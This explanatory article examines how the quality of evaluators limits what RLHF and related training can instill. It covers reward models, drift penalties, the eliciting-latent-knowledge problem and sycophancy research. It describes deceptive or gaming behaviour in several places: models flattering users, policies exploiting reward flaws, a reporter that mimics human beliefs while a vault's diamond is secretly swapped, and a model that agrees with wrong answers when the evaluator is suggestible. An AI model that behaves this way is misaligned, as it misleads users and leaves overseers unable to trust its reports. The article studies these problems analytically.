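# Evaluator quality as a limit on what alignment training can instill

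## How training turns a judgment into behavior

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act in line with what people intend and value. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pursue it mainly through training. They collect judgments of what a model writes and adjust the model to write more of what was judged good. An evaluator is any source of these judgments, such as a paid human rater, a language model, or a program that checks answers automatically.

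If training strengthens the behavior evaluators approve, it seems a model can become only as well aligned as its evaluators can recognize. On this view, a rater who cannot tell a correct medical answer from a plausible wrong one could not train a model to give the correct one. Whether this limit holds depends on how the training works, especially on what evaluators look at and how much of their judgment reaches the model.

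One example can illustrate every stage. A user with influenza says that antibiotics kill viruses and asks a chatbot which one to request from a doctor. The premise is false because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. The model can correct the user or go along with the belief and name a drug.

### Pretraining and imitation

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers give it an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). The training objective stayed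 the same as models grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion.

During pretraining, nobody grades the model's own output. People choose the training text, which is a kind of judgment, but the objective rewards accurate prediction of that text whether it is true or false. The resulting "base model" continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he has revised into September 2026, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then rambles about executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

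The web contains medical pages that correct the belief about antibiotics and forum threads that repeat it, so a base model gives some probability to both kinds of reply. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs is called a policy. Every later stage of training shifts the probabilities in this policy.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. Lambert notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompts so that the model learns to produce replies and not user questions. The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for that model, whose demonstrations covered roughly 13,000 training prompts (*Training language models to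 follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

Suppose one of these contractors is given the flu question. If she writes a correction, training raises the probability of that correction and, to some extent, of similar replies to similar questions. If she shares the user's belief and recommends a drug, the same procedure raises the probability of that recommendation, because the loss does not measure whether a reply is true.

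People now write only a small share of the answers used in this stage. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of which came from other models. For R1, DeepSeek's developers sampled answers from an earlier version of the model and kept about 800,000 after filtering. The evaluator in such a pipeline is the person or program that decides which answers to keep. If a bad answer passes the filter, the model is trained to imitate it like any other.

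### Comparisons and the reward model

Recognizing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and Lambert counts this among the main reasons preference data works so well. Raters compare several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

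On the flu prompt, a rater compares a response that corrects the user's belief with one that recommends a drug. She may choose the correction because it is true or because it is shorter. A rater who shares the user's belief may choose the recommendation because it answers the question. Interfaces sometimes collect comments and extra ratings, but the standard training procedure uses only which answer the rater chose. That answer may be wrong, and chosen only because the alternatives were worse.

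Reinforcement learning needs verdicts on a great many fresh outputs, far more than people can read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs raters prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links the scores to the raters' choices:

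P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the correction scores 1.2 and the drug recommendation scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will pick the correction about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose, which is 0.31 here if the rater chose the correction and 1.31 if the rater chose the recommendation.

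The difference is the log odds that a rater will choose one answer over the other, so it measures how consistently raters choose that answer, not how much better it is. If 73 percent of raters catch a dangerous error in one pair and 73 percent prefer the tidier layout in another, the difference should be about one for both pairs.

Figures of this size are realistic. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their training labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the other labelers' choices with about 70 percent accuracy.

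A reward model is also an imperfect proxy because it can be wrong even when every human judgment in its training data is sensible. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate this with an early experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared short clips of play, and the experimenters fitted a reward model to their choices. The player must climb a ladder to reach an important key, but the trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy's explanation is that human choices partly reflect what people expect to happen next, while the fitting procedure treats the approved position as valuable in itself.

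### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

The policy now writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes the answers that scored well more likely and the others less likely. Unlike imitation, this also gives the policy a signal about what to avoid. InstructGPT used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage, with no human labels. The reward model is now the evaluator, and its scores are the training signal, the only part of anyone's judgment that reaches the policy.

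A policy under this pressure can drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Srivastava and Aggarwal mention incoherent gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function. The usual remedy appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models: a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training then maximizes

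average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes outputs from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their new and their old probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ a constant

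where the constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows where it is heading.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the model corrects the flu user 30 percent of the time and recommends a drug 70 percent of the time, and the scores are still 1.2 and 0.2. The table shows the share of corrections at the optimum for three penalty strengths, both with these scores and with the two scores swapped.

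| β | Corrections, if the correction scores higher by 1 | Corrections, if the recommendation scores higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1% |

With a weak penalty, training turns a preference held by 73 percent of raters into something the model does nearly always, even if those raters are mistaken. The starting model also matters because the formula multiplies by its probabilities, so when two answers get the same score, their relative odds don't change.

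Some developers leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, solves the same problem by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. The raters' choices still determine which response in each pair the training favors.

InstructGPT went through all three stages and could still accept a question's false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises. If so, the problem came from the choice of prompts and could have arisen without any rater approving a bad answer.

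### The evaluators behind the evaluator

Much recent training partly replaces preference scores with automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. These checks still depend on human judgment, because someone wrote the tests and decided that passing them counts as doing the task. If the program checks only the final answer, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning receives full reward.

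The flu reply has no such answer key. For prompts like this, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade the answer. Grading by a language model is called AI feedback. Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles, made the approach widely known. A language model may also write the rubric. Lambert reprints a template that instructs a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, with weights from 1 to 5 and deductions for common mistakes. The criterion "states that antibiotics do not act on viruses" would decide the flu case. If the rubric covers only clarity, warmth and completeness, the reply recommending antibiotics could score higher.

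Researchers also shape the judgments of human raters. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and used reward-model scores to choose among fine-tuned versions of the model. Under their instructions for the final evaluation, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the false premise rather than call the matter unclear. Those instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, whereas helpfulness had come first during training.

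Training can also exaggerate a behavior that labelers were told to reward. The researchers who trained InstructGPT had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. For example, it declined to predict what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed.

By 2026, there were more steps between an evaluator's verdict and the finished model. Lambert reports that Kimi K3's developers merged the skills of nine specialist models into one by distillation, which trains a model to match its teachers. With this method, some of the evaluators' verdicts shape the final model indirectly, through the specialists it is trained to match.

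### Output, behavior, model

Nearly all of these evaluators judge whether an output is good. They see one prompt and one reply, or one attempt at a longer task. Replies to the flu prompt are fairly easy to judge for anyone who knows what antibiotics do.

Judging a model's behavior across many situations is harder than judging a single reply. A somewhat deferential answer may be fine by itself and still belong to a pattern of giving way whenever the user sounds confident. To judge the pattern, someone has to choose a range of situations and look at the replies together. They might check whether the model also corrects users who insist, who claim to be doctors, or who would plainly rather not hear it. Developers make this kind of assessment when they test a model. Ouyang and colleagues report, for example, that on tasks such as summarization InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of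 cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Developers usually use such figures to guide their choices about data and model versions, and seldom include them in the training signal as a score.

Whether a model is aligned depends on what produces its good behavior and what it would do in situations nobody has sampled. Suppose two models both correct a user who thinks antibiotics treat the flu. One does so because it generally tells users the truth when it matters to them. The other produces whatever raters approve, and most raters happen to know about antibiotics. The two models give the same replies wherever raters know the facts, so a rater reading those replies has no reason to score one above the other. They give different replies to questions where the raters are wrong.

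Training therefore relies mostly on judgments of outputs, while alignment is a property of the model. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure honesty. They took an honest model to be one whose statements match its beliefs, but they could not infer what a model believes. They instead measured truthfulness, which evaluators can check by comparing the text with the facts.

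## The argument and the three claims it could be making

The difficulty of telling two such models apart by their replies is one case of a more general argument about the limits of training:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce the outputs that its evaluator scores higher.
2. When two outputs get the same score, training does not favor the better one.
3. Some differences between aligned and misaligned models get no score, or get the wrong one.
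4. Therefore developers cannot rely on training to instill those parts of alignment.

Training favors higher-scored outputs by design, and the premise about equal scores follows closely from that. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for AI coding agents, notes that an evaluator's scores must be spread enough for outputs of different quality to produce different updates to the model. Developers can also discard differences that the scores reflect. The same paper describes a filter that keeps only outputs scoring 8 or more for further fine-tuning. The model imitates every output that passes, so one that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily.

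Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, and how much the conclusion is supposed to rule out.

### Differences that evaluators miss

Alignment researchers commonly hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and it often is once the evaluator has the right criteria. But any evaluator's criteria, written or not, can be incomplete, and noticing what is missing may take more understanding of the subject than meeting the criteria does. For example, a rubric for answers about flu might cover clarity and warmth but not whether the answer wrongly recommends antibiotics. Only an evaluator who knows that antibiotics don't treat flu would notice the omission.

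An evaluator can also know a subject well but lack a fact about the case. A pharmacist grading a reply about painkillers knows which combinations are dangerous, but she cannot tell from the text which other medicines the user takes.

Training on evaluations can therefore work only as far as the evaluations capture what people mean by "aligned". The argument depends only on the claim that evaluators miss some differences that matter. The claim that an evaluator must understand more than the model it grades would be too strong, since a clerk with an answer key can grade a mathematician.

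Comparisons between answers hide such gaps particularly well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why raters might split evenly over a pair. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing models the raters' choices like this:

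log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

The default covers whatever sways raters apart from the merits, such as the order of the answers or how confident each answer sounds. Suppose answer A is 3 points better than answer B because B gives a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph. With full attention (1) and no default, about 95 percent of raters choose A. If they skim and attention drops to 0.1, only 57 percent do. If B also sounds more confident, adding a default of −0.5, A's share falls to 45 percent and the reward model learns to score the dangerous answer higher.

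Collecting more comparisons does not fully make up for inattentive raters. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who are a tenth as attentive must supply about a hundred times as many labels. At zero attention, no number is enough. Developers also cannot recover the true values from the choices alone, because different combinations of value, attention and default produce the same data.

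Xing also constructs a case where the majority is right about every pair and the reward model still gets the ranking wrong. In a simple illustration, A is the best of three answers, C is the worst, and raters compare each pair 100 times. A's advantages are hard to see, so it wins 52 times against B and 52 times against C. B and C are worded alike, which makes C's fault obvious beside B, so B beats C 62 times. In total, A wins 104 times and B wins 110. When raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so B gets the highest score.

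Real data show some sign of this. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people vote between the answers of two language models. Xing found inconsistencies in these votes around loops of models. The inconsistencies are larger than sampling noise would explain, and no single score per model can reproduce them. Uneven attention would produce them, but so could differences in what voters want.

### Ceiling, selection and confirmation

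The conclusion that developers "cannot rely on" training is easy to restate as a stronger claim. At least three different claims are treated as the same limit.

On the ceiling reading, a trained model cannot be better aligned than its evaluator can judge. If so, raters who think antibiotics cure the flu could never train a model that corrects the mistake. People usually mean this version when they say that a model is only as good as its graders.

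The selection reading is a claim about which behaviors training reinforces. Training doesn't favor the better of two behaviors that get the same score, and it reinforces worse behavior when the evaluator errs systematically, meaning in the same direction on a recognizable kind of output. The model's final behavior also depends on where it started and what it learned from other cases.

On the confirmation reading, the limit applies to developers rather than the model, because they cannot choose or trust a training method beyond their best means of checking the model it produces. Suppose they sample a model's outputs and have a judge mark each one as aligned or not. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the error in the resulting percentage into two parts. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so going from 100 outputs to 10,000 cuts it to a tenth.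 Judge error, the gap between what the judge counts as aligned and what people ideally would, stays the same however many outputs the judge marks. Any method developers use to notice that training has gone wrong is also an evaluator and has its own blind spots.

None of these readings implies the next. If a training procedure erased every good habit its evaluator could not recognize, the ceiling reading would be true but the selection reading would be false, because training would favor some behaviors over others with the same score. The selection reading could also be true while the confirmation reading is false. If a mathematician proved that a certain method always yields truthful models, developers could trust the method without being able to check the resulting models. Nobody has such a proof for language models, but the selection reading does not rule one out.

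The confirmation reading doesn't imply the ceiling either, because a model might be honest on questions that nobody can check, even if its developers couldn't know it.

### What happens when two answers score the same

The selection reading has a precise form in the mathematics of training with a drift penalty. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for an answer y, let π(y) be the new probability, and let r(y) be the reward. The quantity to maximize is

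Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

with both sums running over all possible answers. The candidate for the best policy, π*, is the formula that Lambert derives, with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. After substituting this into the quantity above, π₀ cancels and what remains is

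β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The term β log Z does not depend on the new policy. The sum is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep their starting odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* while explaining why reinforcement learning makes models' outputs less varied. They stress that it holds for every value of β. Weakening the penalty makes training more sensitive to differences in score, but it doesn't change the odds between two answers with the same score.

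A user might ask for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw that the raters would not spot. An honest reply points out the flaw, and a flattering reply praises the plan. The table shows how often each of two models, one that starts out mostly honest and one that starts out mostly flattering, gives the honest reply at the optimum with β = 0.25.

| Scores | Honest 90% at the start | Honest 10% at the start |
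|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 10% |
| Flattery one point higher | 14% | 0.2% |
| Honesty one point higher | 99.8% | 86% |

Ninety percent honesty means odds of 9 to 1, and a one-point difference in score multiplies or divides those odds by exp(1/0.25) = e⁴, or about 54.6. The odds fall to 0.165 to 1 (14 percent honesty) if flattery scores higher, and rise to 491 to 1 (99.8 percent) if honesty does.

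The top row counts against the ceiling reading. These raters cannot tell the honest reply from the flattering one, yet the model that began honest stays honest nine times in ten. Because their ratings favor neither kind of reply, training leaves the starting model's honesty in place, just as it leaves flattery in place in a model that began with it.

The middle row shows why a biased evaluator does more harm than one that notices nothing. With β at 0.25, the flattering reply needs an advantage of only 0.55 of a point to bring the mostly honest model down to an even split. The effect grows quickly as the penalty weakens. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used setting, a lead of only 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

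This mathematics sets a ceiling on reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the highest average reward training could reach can be estimated before any training, using samples from the starting model, their scores and a value of β. If honesty scores 1 and flattery 0, that maximum is 0.998 for the honest starting model and 0.86 for the flattering one. The estimate applies to what people want only if the training reward measures it correctly. The same paper acknowledges that developers usually have only proxies, which they fit to limited and noisy preference data.

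### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the end point of training with a drift penalty. Without one, training can make the probabilities of equally scored answers diverge. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyze a simplified learner that maximizes only average reward. In their model, each answer's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward).

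Suppose the model gives an honest reply 60 percent of the time, a flattering reply 30 percent and gibberish 10 percent, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the honest and flattering replies both have an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying each reply's probability by its advantage gives updates of 0.06 and 0.03, so the honest reply gains more. If the starting shares of honesty and flattery were reversed, flattery would gain more in the same way. Replies with equal scores can therefore get different updates, but the difference comes from how likely each reply already was, not from its quality. This is still consistent with the selection reading.

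A larger omission is that the formula handles each prompt separately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, states that the result assumes a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that training can set the probability of each answer to one prompt without affecting the answers to any other. But a real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it correct a false belief about antibiotics may also make it correct a false belief about tax law, even if no rater ever graded a question about tax.

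*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example of behavior changing outside the graded conditions. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. A label in the prompt indicated the evaluator's suggestibility, which was never below 0.5 in training. The researchers then tested the model with a label describing an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

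Under that new label, the model agreed with 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels and 47.6 percent for models trained with shuffled labels. But the effect was unstable, and three of the nine training runs produced models that kept the original model's tendency to agree. The task was also very simple, and some of the graded labels already rewarded telling the truth, so the model only had to continue a trend.

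The same researchers fine-tuned another model on politically slanted articles. Before this training, an AI judge rated the model even-handed on 82 percent of paired political questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the articles lowered that to 49.8 percent. When each training prompt named its article's slant and the test prompt asked for an unbiased article, the figure was 64.8 percent, so the labels recovered only part of the loss.

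The main replies to the argument all depend on what happens outside the graded cases. One is that models generalize beyond the training signal, as when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some of the weaker model's mistakes. Another is that pretraining may already have made the good answer likely, so scoring good and bad answers equally would preserve that tendency. A third is that training may be able to form a character that governs the model's behavior in situations no evaluator checks. On that view, scores matter because they strengthen habits, and the model need not treat a high score as its goal.

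Shared weights alone do not make any of these outcomes more likely than the others. Rewarding the correct flu reply could teach a model to correct false beliefs in general, or to say what raters believe.

### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this ambiguity into a well-known test case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that runs a secure building, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. The system includes a predictor that takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

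Some plans may look good on camera but be disastrous. A plan might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take this tampering into account, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its computations. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to read those computations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

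The trainers can grade the reporter only where people know the answer, so they use scenes in which a weak AI operates the building and its attempts at tampering are obvious. Two kinds of reporter would score well on these scenes. A truthful reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

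In the easy scenes, people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When a more capable AI swaps the diamond for a fake that nobody could detect, the truthful reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

This is a harder problem than the business plan. There, the model produced two different replies that the raters could not rank, so what mattered was the starting odds of each. Here, the graded replies are identical, and the difference lies in how the network arrives at them. What matters now is which of two networks training is more likely to find, and the reward formula gives no information about that.

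Mistakes by the human graders make the problem worse, because if a trick fools them into mislabeling a scene, the human simulator reproduces the wrong label and scores higher than the truthful reporter.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to fix the problem with better data. In one, a person operates the building, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and she exploits one while an observer thinks of only a few others. Her label is right and the observer's would be wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now loses points. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideally careful human who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would match her label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

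Developers could use AI assistants to help people understand and label harder scenes. Christiano and colleagues answer that training a network may uncover facts about the world more efficiently than those facts can be explained to people. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the available resources allow, and fail on scenes just beyond that human's understanding. They conclude that data alone will not determine which reporter training produces, and that developers also need a way to make training more likely to produce the truthful one.

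That has also proved difficult, at least in theory. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up by the Alignment Research Center to its original report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the idea that a human simulator ignores much of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

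Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy that fails in even one conceivable situation. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would answer honestly in hard ones, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. They did not argue that training usually finds the human simulator. Their counterexamples show that the score alone does not determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator. Some other feature of training must determine this, and it might favor the honest reporter.

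### Why accurate evaluation is neither necessary nor sufficient

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an idealized agent that always finds the best policy for its objective, even when conditions change. They also generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever its human or machine evaluator believes.

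One of their theorems shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes with a pattern the agent can pick up, every idealized agent trained on that feedback becomes an evaluation simulator. This is the most extreme case of the selection reading, in which training pushes the agent in the wrong direction. The theorem shows that the training objective rewards simulating the evaluators, but actual networks are not perfect optimizers, so it does not establish that a few patterned errors will turn any chatbot into a simulator of its raters.

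The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other cases. If the training method does not favor any one of the agents that perform equally well on the training cases, it may still produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model might learn to predict whether code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

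Accurate evaluation is therefore not sufficient for alignment, even when it is perfect on every training case. However, the theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent between agents that score the same. Pretraining and network structure may bias a real method toward one such agent over another, and the result would not apply to a method that reliably favored the honest one.

Accurate evaluation is not necessary either. The raters of the business plan could not recognize the honest reply, yet the model gave it nine times in ten because it had behaved that way from the start. On the ceiling reading, good behavior requires accurate evaluation, so this one case refutes that reading as a general law.

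A narrower necessary condition does hold under the standard objective with its drift penalty. For honesty to become more common relative to flattery on some kind of question, either the evaluator must score honesty higher than flattery on those questions, or the model must carry over something it learned from other questions. How often developers must rely on that carry-over depends on how often, and how predictably, their evaluators are wrong.

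## Errors that average out and errors that are learned: human raters and reward models

Evaluators' mistakes do far more damage to training when they follow a pattern than when they are random. A rater can pick the worse answer almost one time in three and still supply good training data if the mistakes are random. But even a few mistakes can teach a model to flatter users if they all fall on the same kind of question.

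### Two raters and 101 votes

Suppose raters choose between a better and a worse answer, and each rater picks the worse one 30 percent of the time, at random, whatever the question. If developers collect 101 votes on every question and go with the majority, the majority is wrong only when at least 51 raters pick the worse answer, which happens about once in 77,000 questions. Smaller panels are wrong more often, 2.6 percent of the time with 21 raters and 16 percent with five.

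Now suppose each of the 101 raters is right on 95 percent of questions. The other 5 percent are the questions where the user states a false belief, and on these every rater picks the answer that agrees with the user. The majority vote is therefore wrong on all of them, which is 50 questions in a set of 1,000.

Errors that raters share carry over into training. When 70 percent of raters prefer a correction, the reward model learns a moderate gap in its favor, and training strengthens the right habit. But if every rater prefers the flattering answer, no finite gap in scores fits the votes perfectly, so fitting the model keeps widening the gap in favor of flattery until something else in the procedure stops it.

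Developers rarely buy 101 votes on one question, but a learner can also average out random errors across questions. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) worked out the theory for a simple case, in which each correct label is flipped independently with some probability η. The learner then picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

The true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a share e of the cases disagrees with

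η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = η + e(1 − 2η)

When the noise rate η is 0.3, the true rule disagrees with 30 percent of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the cases disagrees with 34 percent. Given enough examples, the learner can detect that difference. It doesn't need to know η in advance, because it can estimate any η below one half. Finding the best rule can take an impractical amount of computation, but the data are sufficient to identify it.

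Random error increases the number of training examples needed, but it doesn't teach the model the wrong thing. That number grows roughly with the inverse square of 1 − 2η, where η is the error rate, so raising the error rate from 30 to 45 percent means about 16 times as many examples are needed.

The same formula separates the three kinds of evaluator error if η is measured for one kind of question at a time.

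| Chance that a rater picks the worse answer on this kind of question | Kind of error | Majority of many votes | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one half | Random error | Almost surely right | Toward the better answer |
| One half | Blind spot | A coin toss | None |
| Above one half | Systematic error | Almost surely wrong | Toward the worse answer |

A model can learn an error of the last kind only if the text contains something that identifies the cases where it occurs, such as a user's stated belief.

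Developers can also try to work out which raters to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that common training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates how often each rater gives each verdict when the true preference is A, B or a tie. It alternates between guessing the true preferences from the votes and using those guesses to update its estimates for each rater.

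In a simplified version with no ties, suppose two raters who are right 60 percent of the time choose A, and one who is right 95 percent of the time chooses B. The odds in favor of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12 to 1, so the method would put the chance that B is better at 89 percent. It then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree, and a unanimous pair can count nearly twice as much as an evenly split one.

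This helps with careless raters and individual quirks, but not with a mistake that all the raters share. If all five raters hold the user's false belief, their unanimous vote gets full weight, and their agreement makes them look reliable.

### What raters prefer when the user is wrong

A preference for flattery is the best-studied systematic error in human ratings. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's public preference dataset, hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features.

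Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so what a model learns from these raters depends on which they favor when truthfulness and agreement conflict.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a flattering answer, which agreed persuasively with the user, with two truthful answers, a bare correction and a correction that also explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. Much of that gap may be due to the missing explanation, because the explained correction usually scored higher than the flattering answer. On the hardest misconceptions,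 though, the flattering answer still beat the explained correction 45 percent of the time.

The researchers made the comparison deliberately tough. For each misconception, they sampled 4,096 false, flattering answers, kept the one that another reward model scored highest, and compared it with an ordinary truthful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also showed each pair of answers, one flattering and one an explained correction, to five crowd-workers who did not hold the misconception themselves and had no internet access. The workers mostly preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers suggest pooling more people's votes as one remedy. By the arithmetic above, pooling helps on misconceptions where most raters prefer the truth, but makes the results worse where most don't.

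The effect on trained models was mixed. When the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed too. Reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

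In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) show where the preference for agreement is concentrated. They note that agreeing with a user is often right, so they graded both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. Their AI grader matched human judgments on about 92 percent of test items. They applied it to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

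| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is justified. For valid factual claims, raters favored the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differ sharply on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, where a good answer would push back. For these claims, raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in hh-rlhf, but favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

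One likely reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters are users rating answers to their own questions, whereas the crowd-workers behind hh-rlhf were asked to imagine that they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate this cause, but it does weaken the claim that people in general prefer to be flattered. Chatbot Arena's raters come closest to the second group in the example, since their errors cluster where correction is needed.

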